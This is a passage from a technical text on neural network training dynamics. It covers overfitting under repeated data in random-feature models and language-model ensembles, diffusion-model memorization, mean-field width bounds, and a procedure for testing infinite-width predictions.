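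This is a random-feature model. Each φᵢ acts like a hidden neuron whose incoming weights never change. If v lists the errors in the coefficients, v = w* − Aᵀw/N, the test loss is Σₖ λₖvₖ² plus the variance of the noise. Without noise, a gradient step of size η on a minibatch of B examples changes v to

v − η (AᵀA/N)(ΨᵀΨ/B) v

where Ψ lists the components of those examples. Both matrices in brackets are symmetric, but their product usually is not. Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that this makes overfitting possible. The directions along which the error decays are no longer perpendicular, so two parts of the error can nearly cancel at first. If one part then fades faster than the other, the total error grows.

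### How the equations remember a minibatch

Yang and colleagues assume that the minibatches return in the same order in every epoch. They label each update by its epoch e and its position j within the epoch, and derive dynamical mean-field equations whose correlation and response functions connect pairs of updates. Without label noise, the residual on a typical example of minibatch j obeys

r(e, j) = u(e, j) + (1/B) Σ R(e, j; e′, j) r(e′, j)

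where the sum runs over all earlier epochs e′. As in the high-dimensional equations for a single neuron, the Gaussian term u is the error on a fresh example, and the response R adds the lasting effect of earlier updates on this one.

The position j is the same everywhere in the equation because different minibatches contain independent examples. With 4 minibatches and 3 epochs, the equations include data correlations for only 36 of the 144 pairs of updates. A second feedback term, from the random features, connects every pair, since all updates pass through the same matrix A.

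During the first epoch the sum is empty, so the average loss on each minibatch just before its update equals the test loss. From the second epoch on, earlier updates on the same examples have moved their residuals toward zero, so the training loss drops below the test loss.

Yang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of components and updates and a small enough learning rate, the error in the predicted test loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N + 1/√B. The constants depend on the number of updates, so this doesn't guarantee accuracy late in training. Their simulations are better evidence for that stage, because the predicted curves followed the simulated losses, including the late rise, across different widths, batch sizes and numbers of models.

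### Growth like the square root of time

The rise is strongest when the number of trainable weights equals the number of training examples, N = n. The model can then barely fit its data, and some eigenvalues s of the kernel matrix K/n are very close to zero. Averaged over random draws, the eigenvalue density near zero is proportional to 1/√s.

A simplified version of the argument uses only this density. As in the earlier example with two kernel modes, fitting a direction with eigenvalue s takes a time of about 1/s and a squared weight proportional to 1/s. By time t, gradient flow has fitted the directions with s above 1/t, so the total squared weight is about

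∫ (1/√s)(1/s) ds = 2(√t − 1)

with s running from 1/t to 1. On new inputs, these large weights also multiply combinations of components that the training inputs did not contain. This adds a test error proportional to the squared weight, which therefore grows like √t.

The test loss keeps growing only on average over draws of the data and features. In any single draw, the smallest eigenvalue is above zero, so the test loss eventually levels off, and a single training run may show the rise for only a limited time. The average keeps growing because increasingly rare draws with even smaller eigenvalues contribute ever larger errors. If the ratio of N to n is fixed at a value other than 1, the average also stops growing.

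To find when the rise begins, Yang and colleagues let the variances fall like λₖ = k^(−b) and the target's power in each component like λₖw*ₖ² = k^(−a), with b > 1 and 1 < a < b + 1. Without label noise, growth at N = n sets in at times of order n^b, and its size is then about

n^(−(a − 1 + b/2)) √t

For b = 2, doubling both the data and the width multiplies the wait by four. Each epoch contains twice as many updates, so the number of useful epochs doubles. This agrees in direction with *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a theoretical study of how many fresh examples repeated passes are worth in linear regression. The language models needed slightly fewer epochs on larger corpora, but Yang and colleagues held the model size fixed in that comparison, so it doesn't test the prediction.

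Errors in the training labels add to the growth. Under some further assumptions, their contribution is about σ²n^(a − 1) times the target's, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. For a = 2, σ² = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this factor is about 10, so even weak noise can contribute more than the target when the data set is large.

### Why averaging several models delays the best stopping time

Suppose E models train on the same data with independent random features, and we average their outputs. Let C_self be the expected squared error of one model, and C_cross the expected product of two different models' errors on the same input. The test loss of the average is

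C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/E

The directions with tiny eigenvalues depend on each model's own features, so the errors that grow like √t differ between models. Averaging E models divides these errors by E. The shared error C_cross stays bounded, and longer training is worthwhile as long as C_cross keeps falling.

If all the target coefficients w*ₖ have the same size, for example, C_cross approaches its limit like D/t, while the growing part of the loss is H√t/E, for some constants D and H. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

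t = (2DE/H)^(2/3)

With eight times as many models, one should train each of them four times as long. Two other stopping laws hold if the coefficients shrink or grow with k:

| Target coefficients | Shared error C_cross | Best stopping time for large E | Exponent predicted for E = 16 to 256 | Exponent in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink with k (a > b) | Falls toward its limit like 1/√t | Proportional to E | 0.86 | 0.78 |
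| Equal (a = b) | Falls toward its limit like 1/t | Proportional to E^(2/3) | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Grow with k (a < b) | Reaches a minimum, then rises to its limit | Stays bounded | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The last two columns come from tests with b = 2, N = n = 128 and 20 random data sets. The exponents predicted for these ensemble sizes differ from the limiting values of 1, 2/3 and 0, but all three predictions lie within the simulations' 95% intervals.

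Widening a single model can be a better use of extra computing power than averaging several. In simulations that started from N = n/2, widening was better at small compute budgets. Averaging was better at large ones if no model could be wider than n. When Yang and colleagues allowed widths up to 16n, the widest single model beat averages of up to 32 models with N = n. Averaging models of width 16n lowered the loss further. Averaging near N = n therefore helps partly because single models do unusually badly there.

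### What carries over to language models

Yang and colleagues also averaged the output scores of language models. Averaging four models with 85 million parameters each gave a held-out loss 0.16 nats per token lower than that of one model twice as wide, with the same total number of parameters (not counting embeddings) and the same training budget. A nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms, so a loss 0.16 nats lower means that the correct token typically gets a probability about 17% higher. Across six model sizes, averaging four models lowered the loss by 0.12 to 0.20 nats compared with using one wider or deeper model.

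In a separate test with 20 models trained on 20 million tokens, the part of the loss that averaging can remove shrank roughly as 1/E when E models were averaged. This part hardly changed during the first 1,000 updates, then grew about tenfold by epoch 40. This is good evidence that differences between the models cause much of the late rise in loss, as in the random-feature model.

The theory predicts the 1/E dependence quantitatively, but this result follows from a general expansion of the cross-entropy and doesn't depend on random features. Its other predictions match the language models only qualitatively. It predicts a minimum followed by a rise, and a later minimum for averaged models, but not the 9 to 14 epochs or the 0.16 nats. The best stopping epoch grew like E^0.27, or about 45% longer training with four models. That exponent matches none of the three limiting laws, though four models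 are too few to test laws for large E.

Yang and colleagues say that a quantitative comparison would have to include feature learning and the optimizer. It would also have to relate the random-feature model's N and n to a language model's parameters and tokens. Nobody has shown that one token counts as one example, so an 85-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens may not be close to N = n, even though the two counts are similar.

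### When diffusion models start to memorize

A random-feature calculation matches trained networks more closely when the networks generate images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images, then generates new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. If it minimized its training loss perfectly, it would only reproduce its training images.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Models with about 4 million parameters produced good images after roughly 100,000 steps, however many photographs they were trained on. Memorization began after about 300n steps, where n is the number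 of training photographs. With 1,024 photographs, none of the generated images were memorized at 190,000 steps, but 47% were at 1.62 million.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether memorization simply requires seeing each image a certain number of times, since 300n steps at a fixed batch size is the same number of epochs for every n. They used all the images in every step, so after any given number of steps, every model had seen each of its images the same number of times. The time to memorize still grew in proportion to n. The FineWeb experiments had no such control.

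Doubling the network's width halved both the time to produce good images and the time to memorize. This suggests that wider networks simply trained faster at the same learning rate, and that the ratio between the two times depends mainly on n.

#### Two groups of eigenvalues

To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analyzed a two-layer network with N fixed random neurons and a trained output layer, on Gaussian data with d coordinates. In their units, a direction with eigenvalue s takes a time of about (N/d)/s to learn. If N is much larger than n, and n much larger than d, the eigenvalues that affect the loss form two separate groups:

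| Number of directions | Typical eigenvalue | Time to learn | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| About d | N/d | About 1 | Training and test loss both fall |
| About n | N/n | About n/d | Training loss falls, test loss rises |

The small eigenvalues correspond to detail specific to individual training examples. With 32 times as many examples as coordinates, the network learns this detail about 32 times later than the general structure of the data, ignoring constants. If n exceeds N, the network cannot memorize its data however long it trains, but some gap between training and test loss remains.

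The calculation correctly predicts that memorization time grows in proportion to n, but the factor of 300 comes from the experiments. The same proportionality held for a different network trained on two overlapping Gaussian clouds, with both gradient descent and Adam, though Adam needed far fewer steps. The image models had at most 16 million parameters, so the law is less certain to hold for large commercial image generators.

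### What fixed features leave out

Both random-feature calculations predict late changes in the loss, but their hidden neurons are fixed, so the representation can't change. We therefore can't infer from a rising test loss in these models whether a real network is also gaining or losing features.

Feature learning may also affect how soon overfitting begins. One can test whether this matters for a particular network by comparing it with a linearized checkpoint, as suggested above for delayed generalization. If both versions reach their lowest test loss at about the same time, a fixed-feature theory is probably adequate for choosing when to stop.

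## Checking that the network is wide enough for the training time

Infinite-width equations describe a real network only if it is wide enough, whether its features stay fixed or change during training. Most of the theorems behind these equations fix a training time t, then let the width N grow. In practice N is fixed and training continues, and the order can matter a great deal. Suppose finite width causes an error of t/N. At any fixed time this error vanishes as N grows, but in a network with N = 1,000 it grows from 0.01 at t = 10 to 1 at t = 1,000.

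### How small errors compound

To track the error, give each neuron of a real network a partner with the same starting weights that follows the mean-field equation. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the weights of neuron i and those of its partner. It starts at zero and grows because the real network has only a random sample of N neurons, so the potential Ψ that moves them is off by about 1/√N. If existing errors also grow at a rate of at most C, the largest error δ satisfies

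dδ/dt ≤ Cδ + 1/√N

which gives δ ≤ (e^(Ct) − 1)/(C√N). For C = 1, this standard bound is roughly e^t/√N.

| Time t | Width at which the bound equals 1 | Width at which the bound equals 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 740 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 485 million | 49 billion |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 7 × 10⁸⁸ |

An error of 1 is as large as the weights themselves, so at t = 10 a useful guarantee needs N well above 500 million. Doubling the width extends the guaranteed time by only 0.35. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, point out that bounds of this kind cover times up to about log d, where d is the input dimension, while many targets take a time that grows like a power of d. ("Propagation of chaos" is the physicists' name for neurons that start independent and stay nearly so.)

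The standard bound assumes the fastest possible growth at every moment. To do better, Glasgow and colleagues follow the errors themselves, which to a first approximation obey

dΔᵢ/dt = DᵢΔᵢ − (1/N) Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔⱼ + a sampling error of order 1/√N

The matrix Dᵢ is minus the second derivative of Ψ at neuron i's position. Where Ψ curves downward, as on a ridge, neurons that start close together move apart and errors grow. The term with H describes how errors in the other neurons affect neuron i. Those errors change the network's output and therefore the residuals, and training counteracts this change. On its own, this term can only reduce the mean squared error in the weights.

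### Polynomial width for single-index targets

For a single-index target, let z be the component of a neuron's weight vector along the target direction u. While z is small, it grows roughly as

dz/dt = z^(k−1)

Here k is the information exponent, the lowest degree that appears when the target function is expanded in Hermite polynomials (a standard family for Gaussian inputs). A large k means that a poorly aligned neuron gets very little signal. A small error δ in z grows at the rate

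dδ/dt = (k − 1) z^(k−2) δ = (k − 1) · (dz/dt)/z · δ

The error's growth rate is therefore tied to the neuron's speed. Glasgow and colleagues call this property self-concordance. A neuron barely amplifies errors while it stays near its starting point, and the total amplification is (z(t)/z(0))^(k−1), however long the neuron takes to reach z(t).

With d = 10,000 and k = 4, a typical neuron starts at z = 0.01 and takes about 5,000 units of time to align. During that time, an error in its position grows by a factor of about a million. The standard bound uses the fastest growth rate, 3, for the whole period, which gives an upper limit of e^15,000 on that factor.

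Errors can also spread between neurons. One neuron might amplify an error as it aligns and pass it through H to a neuron that aligns later, and repeated moderate growth of this kind could become exponential overall. Glasgow and colleagues show that this does not happen for single-index targets, because neurons that have not yet aligned point in widely scattered directions, so the average effect of one on the others is small. Near the target direction, Ψ curves upward, which moves stray neurons back toward it.

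A width of d^(13k) and a training set of d^(11k) examples are provably enough for the network to follow the mean-field equation until it reaches any chosen test error. This result matters because both requirements grow as powers of d rather than exponentially. The numbers themselves are useless in practice, since d = 10 and k = 4 already require a width of 10⁵². The theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, first-layer weights of fixed length, fixed output weights and a σ that matches the target function exactly. It does not cover a long slow tail after the network reaches the chosen error.

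Their simulations suggest that far smaller widths suffice. They started each narrow network from a subset of a much wider network's neurons, so they could compare the two neuron by neuron. With 32 input coordinates and widths N from 4,096 upward, the squared difference between the outputs fell at least as fast as 1/N for every target they tried. The output difference also fell almost steadily during training, even though the differences between matching neurons' weights kept growing roughly in proportion to time. Glasgow and colleagues were looking for a target on which the approximation fails and did not find one, although several of their targets violated the theorem's assumptions.

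The mean-field prediction should fail if the weights can grow without limit and σ is homogeneous, because an infinitely wide network can then learn from neurons that a real network does not contain. For k = 4 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants, about one neuron in 10⁴³ starts with an alignment of 0.1 instead of 0.01. These neurons grow exponentially, and the infinite network learns the target by about t = 100. A network of realistic width has no such neurons and needs until t is on the order of 10,000, so the mean-field prediction would be too early by a factor of about 100.

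### Bounds that hold for all times

Errors grow more slowly once the residuals are small. Ψ is an average of residuals times neuron outputs, so its curvature, and with it Dᵢ, is at most C√L, where L is the mean squared error above the noise level. From the start of training to time t, errors can therefore grow by a factor of at most

exp(C ∫ √L dt)

In *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, Glasgow and Bruna (2026) used this fact to derive a bound that holds for all times. The table gives the factor when C = 1 and the loss falls as (1 + t)^(−c).

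| Exponent c | Largest growth by t = 1,000 | Largest growth at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1,001 | No limit |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ | No limit |

If the loss falls faster than 1/t², the amplification is finite, but the sampling error keeps adding to Δ and could push the weights off by about t/√N. Glasgow and Bruna avoid this problem by bounding the output error, which can stay small even when the weights drift far.

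Suppose the kernel has eigenvalue λ = 0.0001 in some direction, in a network with N = 10,000. Moving the weights by one unit in this direction changes the output by √λ = 0.01. The sampling error in the output is about 1/√N = 0.01, which pushes the weights along this direction at a rate of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Training pulls them back at a rate of λ times their displacement, so the displacement approaches 1 after a time of about 10,000, when the output is off by only 0.01.

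This argument leaves out terms in Δ², which Glasgow and Bruna can control only up to a time of order N^(1/6). After that, they rely on gradient flow never increasing the loss. Suppose that at this time the infinite network's output is within 0.02 of the target and the real network's output is within 0.01 of the infinite network's. The real network is then within 0.03 of the target. Both networks stay at least this close to the target, so their outputs never differ by more than 0.05 from then on.

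The squared difference between the outputs is then at most of order N^(−c/6) for c between 2 and 6, and of order 1/N for faster decay, multiplied by a power of d. A finite training set and finite steps add errors that shrink as n grows and as the step size falls. The constants are again so large that, for c = 3, the corollary gives no information even in the most favourable case unless the network has more than 10³⁴ neurons per input coordinate.

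The requirement on the loss is more restrictive because it excludes many slow late phases. The power laws that Velikanov and Yarotsky derived have exponents of 1/(d + 1) and 3/(d + 1), which never exceed 2. Glasgow and Bruna say that many real tasks also improve too slowly, and cite the scaling laws of language models. They do not know whether the approximation fails in those cases.

Some smooth targets seem to qualify. In a network of width 32,768 with 128 input coordinates, the integral of √L levelled off for all four targets tested, which differed in smoothness. With two input coordinates, it kept growing for the least smooth target. These experiments used rectified linear neurons, which the theorem does not cover.

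### Fluctuations that shrink during training

An upper bound gives little idea of how large the deviation from the limit typically is. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved that the distribution of a trained network's weights is approximately the mean-field distribution plus a Gaussian correction of size 1/√N. *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (Descours and Lacour, 2026) extends this result to quantities computed from the weights, such as the loss or a prediction. To first order, the deviation in such a quantity is the quantity's derivative with respect to the weight distribution, applied to the Gaussian correction.

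Quadrupling the width should therefore halve the spread between random seeds, except for quantities whose derivative is zero. For example, if the infinite network has reached the lowest possible loss, a real network's excess loss comes from the square of the correction and shrinks like 1/N.

Descours and Lacour also give a formula for the size of the fluctuations in suitable quantities. One part comes from the random starting weights, and the other comes from the minibatch noise accumulated up to time t, which is smaller for larger batches. Their result holds at each fixed time, so it doesn't rule out fluctuations that keep growing as training continues.

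They also give a condition for some measurements to determine another quantity, at least locally: any small change in the weight distribution that leaves the measurements unchanged must also leave the other quantity unchanged. Outputs on the training set usually don't determine predictions on new inputs in this sense, so agreement between two widths on the training loss is weak evidence that their test predictions agree.

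#### Why training can reduce the spread

Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020), in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, studied how fluctuations behave over long times. They compared them with the error from drawing N fresh neurons from the mean-field distribution. If g is the output of one neuron and f the average over all neurons, the variance of this resampling error is

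(average of g² − f²)/N

With an average g² of 1, f = 0.5 and N = 1,000, the typical error is about 0.027. Chen and colleagues proved that in very wide networks, the fluctuations on the training data stay within a bound set by this resampling error throughout training. If the infinite network ends up fitting the training data exactly, these fluctuations eventually become much smaller than 1/√N.

The reason is easiest to see when the infinite network already fits the data. A real network's output then differs from the targets by G/√N, for some random function G. This difference is a residual like any other, so on the training data it shrinks at the rates set by the kernel's eigenvalues. If these are 1 and 0.001, as in the earlier two-mode example, differences between seeds disappear within a few units of time along the fast mode but last for thousands along the slow one.

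Pham and Nguyen proved in *Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks* (2021) that this also happens in deeper networks. If the infinite network starts at a global optimum, the variance between finite networks never increases and tends to zero. If it reaches the optimum by training, the variance still tends to zero, provided the error falls fast enough. For a quadratic loss, this means faster than 1/t⁶, which is also where Glasgow and Bruna's bound reaches its best rate of 1/N. Pham and Nguyen assume smooth neurons with bounded outputs, full-batch training and no weight decay.

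The experiment used three-layer networks with widths from 50 to 400, trained on 100 images to separate two groups of handwritten digits. The networks reached a global optimum after about 10,000 iterations. The variance between networks, multiplied by N, then fell quickly, while the resampling variance did not change. Training itself therefore removed the differences between networks, at least on this small problem.

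These results take N to infinity before t, so they do not establish how long a network of width 1,000 stays close to its infinite-width limit. They also concern only outputs on the training distribution, so if that distribution is a finite training set, they do not cover predictions on new inputs.

#### Fluctuations that become a bias

Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated fluctuations of order 1/√N around their DMFT equations, including in networks that learn features strongly. Feature learning can reduce the variance of the final kernel and predictions in two-layer networks, but kernel variance can build up from layer to layer in deeper networks. They also found that random variation in the initial weights can slow learning.

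Random variation between seeds can slow learning on average. Suppose a residual shrinks like e^(−λt), where λ is 0.9 for half of the seeds and 1.1 for the other half. The average residual is 13% larger than e^(−t), the residual at the average rate, when t = 5, and 3.8 times as large when t = 20. Averaging over more seeds doesn't remove this difference, because the average itself has shifted. A kernel error that hardly matters early in training can therefore distort the late loss, at least in relative terms.

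### Why overfitting at times of order N is still possible

Some of these theorems hold for all times, but Montanari and Urbani's network starts to overfit noisy data at times comparable to N. A rough estimate shows where this timescale comes from and why it is consistent with the theorems.

Suppose there are n = Nd training examples with noise of order one in their labels, and the input weights have fixed length. Even if a neuron turns to the direction that best matches the noise, its output correlates with the noise by only about √(d/n) = 1/√N. To fit the noise, the output weights must therefore grow to about √N. The same weak correlation drives their growth, so they grow at a rate of about 1/√N and take a time of about N to reach √N. For N = 10,000, the output weights grow at a rate of about 0.01 and have to reach about 100, which takes about 10,000 units of time.

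Glasgow and Bruna's theorem assumes fixed output weights, so the network can fit only a small part of the noise, and the error from using a finite training set stays small. They expect the result to extend to trained output weights but haven't checked every detail. One can also apply their argument to the training loss L by comparing the real network with an infinitely wide one trained on the same noisy examples. The argument would then require L to fall faster than 1/t². If L stays at a positive value until a time of order N, the integral of √L grows in proportion to N and the bound grows exponentially with N.

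Chen and colleagues and Pham and Nguyen let N go to infinity first, which pushes overfitting of this kind beyond any finite time.

### Comparing networks of different widths

The theorems require widths much larger than those that work in simulations, so measurement is a better guide for a particular network. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of width on a large scale in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales*. On CIFAR-5m, a collection of millions of synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10, networks of different realistic widths had nearly the same loss curves throughout training and made nearly the same predictions on individual test images. On ImageNet and in language modelling, the networks agreed early in training, but the differences between widths grew later. Networks that agree when the late phase begins may therefore differ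 by the time it ends.

Vyas and colleagues traced the differences to two causes. One is variance from the random initial weights, which shrinks like 1/N and which averaging the outputs of several networks removes. The other is a bias of narrow networks, which remains after averaging. If f_ref is the output of the widest network available (ideally averaged over seeds), the two add up:

average squared distance to f_ref = variance between seeds + (average output − f_ref)²

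Suppose eight networks of width 1,000 have an average squared distance of 0.010 and a variance of 0.008. The last term is then 0.002. But averaging eight networks still leaves an eighth of their variance, which is 0.001, so the bias accounts for only about 0.001 of the term.

In their experiments, averages of narrow networks performed worse than a single wide network, so the bias mattered. But Yang and colleagues found that averaging four language models beat a single wider one when the models were trained repeatedly on a small text. Repeated data make random differences between models harmful late in training, so whether these differences or the bias matter more probably depends on how often the data repeat.

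A trend across widths can also come from a change in how lazy the networks are, meaning how little feature learning they do. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi et al., 2025) studies continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, and finds that greater width helps only when it also reduces feature learning. So if the output scale changes with width in a comparison, forgetting could drop because the wider networks are lazier, not because they are closer to the mean-field limit.

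#### How the agreement time depends on width

The time at which networks of two widths start to give different results is useful to know. One can choose a tolerance, record when each network exceeds it, and repeat this at four times the width.

| Effect of quadrupling N on the agreement time | Error growth that would produce it |
|---|---|
| Increases by a fixed amount | e^(Ct)/√N, from unstable neuron positions |
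| Doubles | t/√N, from steady accumulation of sampling error |
| Quadruples | t/N, as for overfitting at times of order N |
| Hardly changes | An error that does not shrink with N, often from inconsistent scaling |

These patterns only suggest a cause. Kernel change in a lazy network, for instance, can also appear at times proportional to √N or N.

#### Using a frozen kernel as a baseline

Agreement between widths doesn't show that late feature learning matters, since lazy networks of different widths also agree. The linearized checkpoint suggested earlier for delayed generalization and overfitting can serve as a baseline for testing this. Finding only a small change in the kernel can't replace that comparison. The late kernels that Zhou and colleagues tracked stayed within a narrow cone of directions, but even a 10-degree turn changes a kernel by about 17% of its size, which is too much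 to count as lazy.

### A procedure for testing a prediction

1. **Fix the prediction before the late phase.** Estimate the output scale, noise level, kernel eigenvalues and any other constants from data up to the point where the training loss flattens. Then write down which quantity should change, by how much and when, together with the error that would count as a failure. Constants fitted to the late data make agreement much less convincing, as with the boundary curves in Pracher and colleagues' grokking grids.

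2. **Train at three or more widths.** Widths of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 are a reasonable start for a two-layer network. Use the same data and the same scaling rule for the outputs and learning rate at every width. Decide in advance whether n stays fixed or grows with N, because this can change when overfitting begins. Continue training to at least twice the predicted time of the change.

3. **Use several seeds at each width.** Eight are usually enough to separate a large bias from variance, though not a small one. Compare predictions on new inputs and the alignment or kernel quantity in question, as well as the loss. To compare individual neurons, start each narrow network from a subset of the widest network's neurons, but keep these runs separate from the independent seeds.

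4. **Find how the agreement time changes with width.** If the late change happens at the same time at every width, a limit at fixed t can predict it. If the time doubles whenever N doubles, the calculation has to let t grow with N. If even the two widest networks disagree before the change happens, neither is wide enough to test the infinite-width prediction.

5. **Run the frozen-kernel baseline.** Start the linearized network at the point where the training loss flattens. If it predicts the late change as well as the full theory does, the experiment gives no evidence that the change depended on further feature learning.

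6. **Compare the prediction with the widest networks.** Use the spread between seeds to judge the difference. Suppose the theory predicts that the test loss will start to rise at t = 4,000, and the eight widest networks show the rise at 5,200 on average, with a standard deviation of 300. The standard error of that average is about 106, so chance cannot explain the gap. If the average is 5,900 at a quarter of the width, finite width probably explains part of the gap. If it is again 5,200, the more likely explanation is a wrong assumption or a badly estimated constant.
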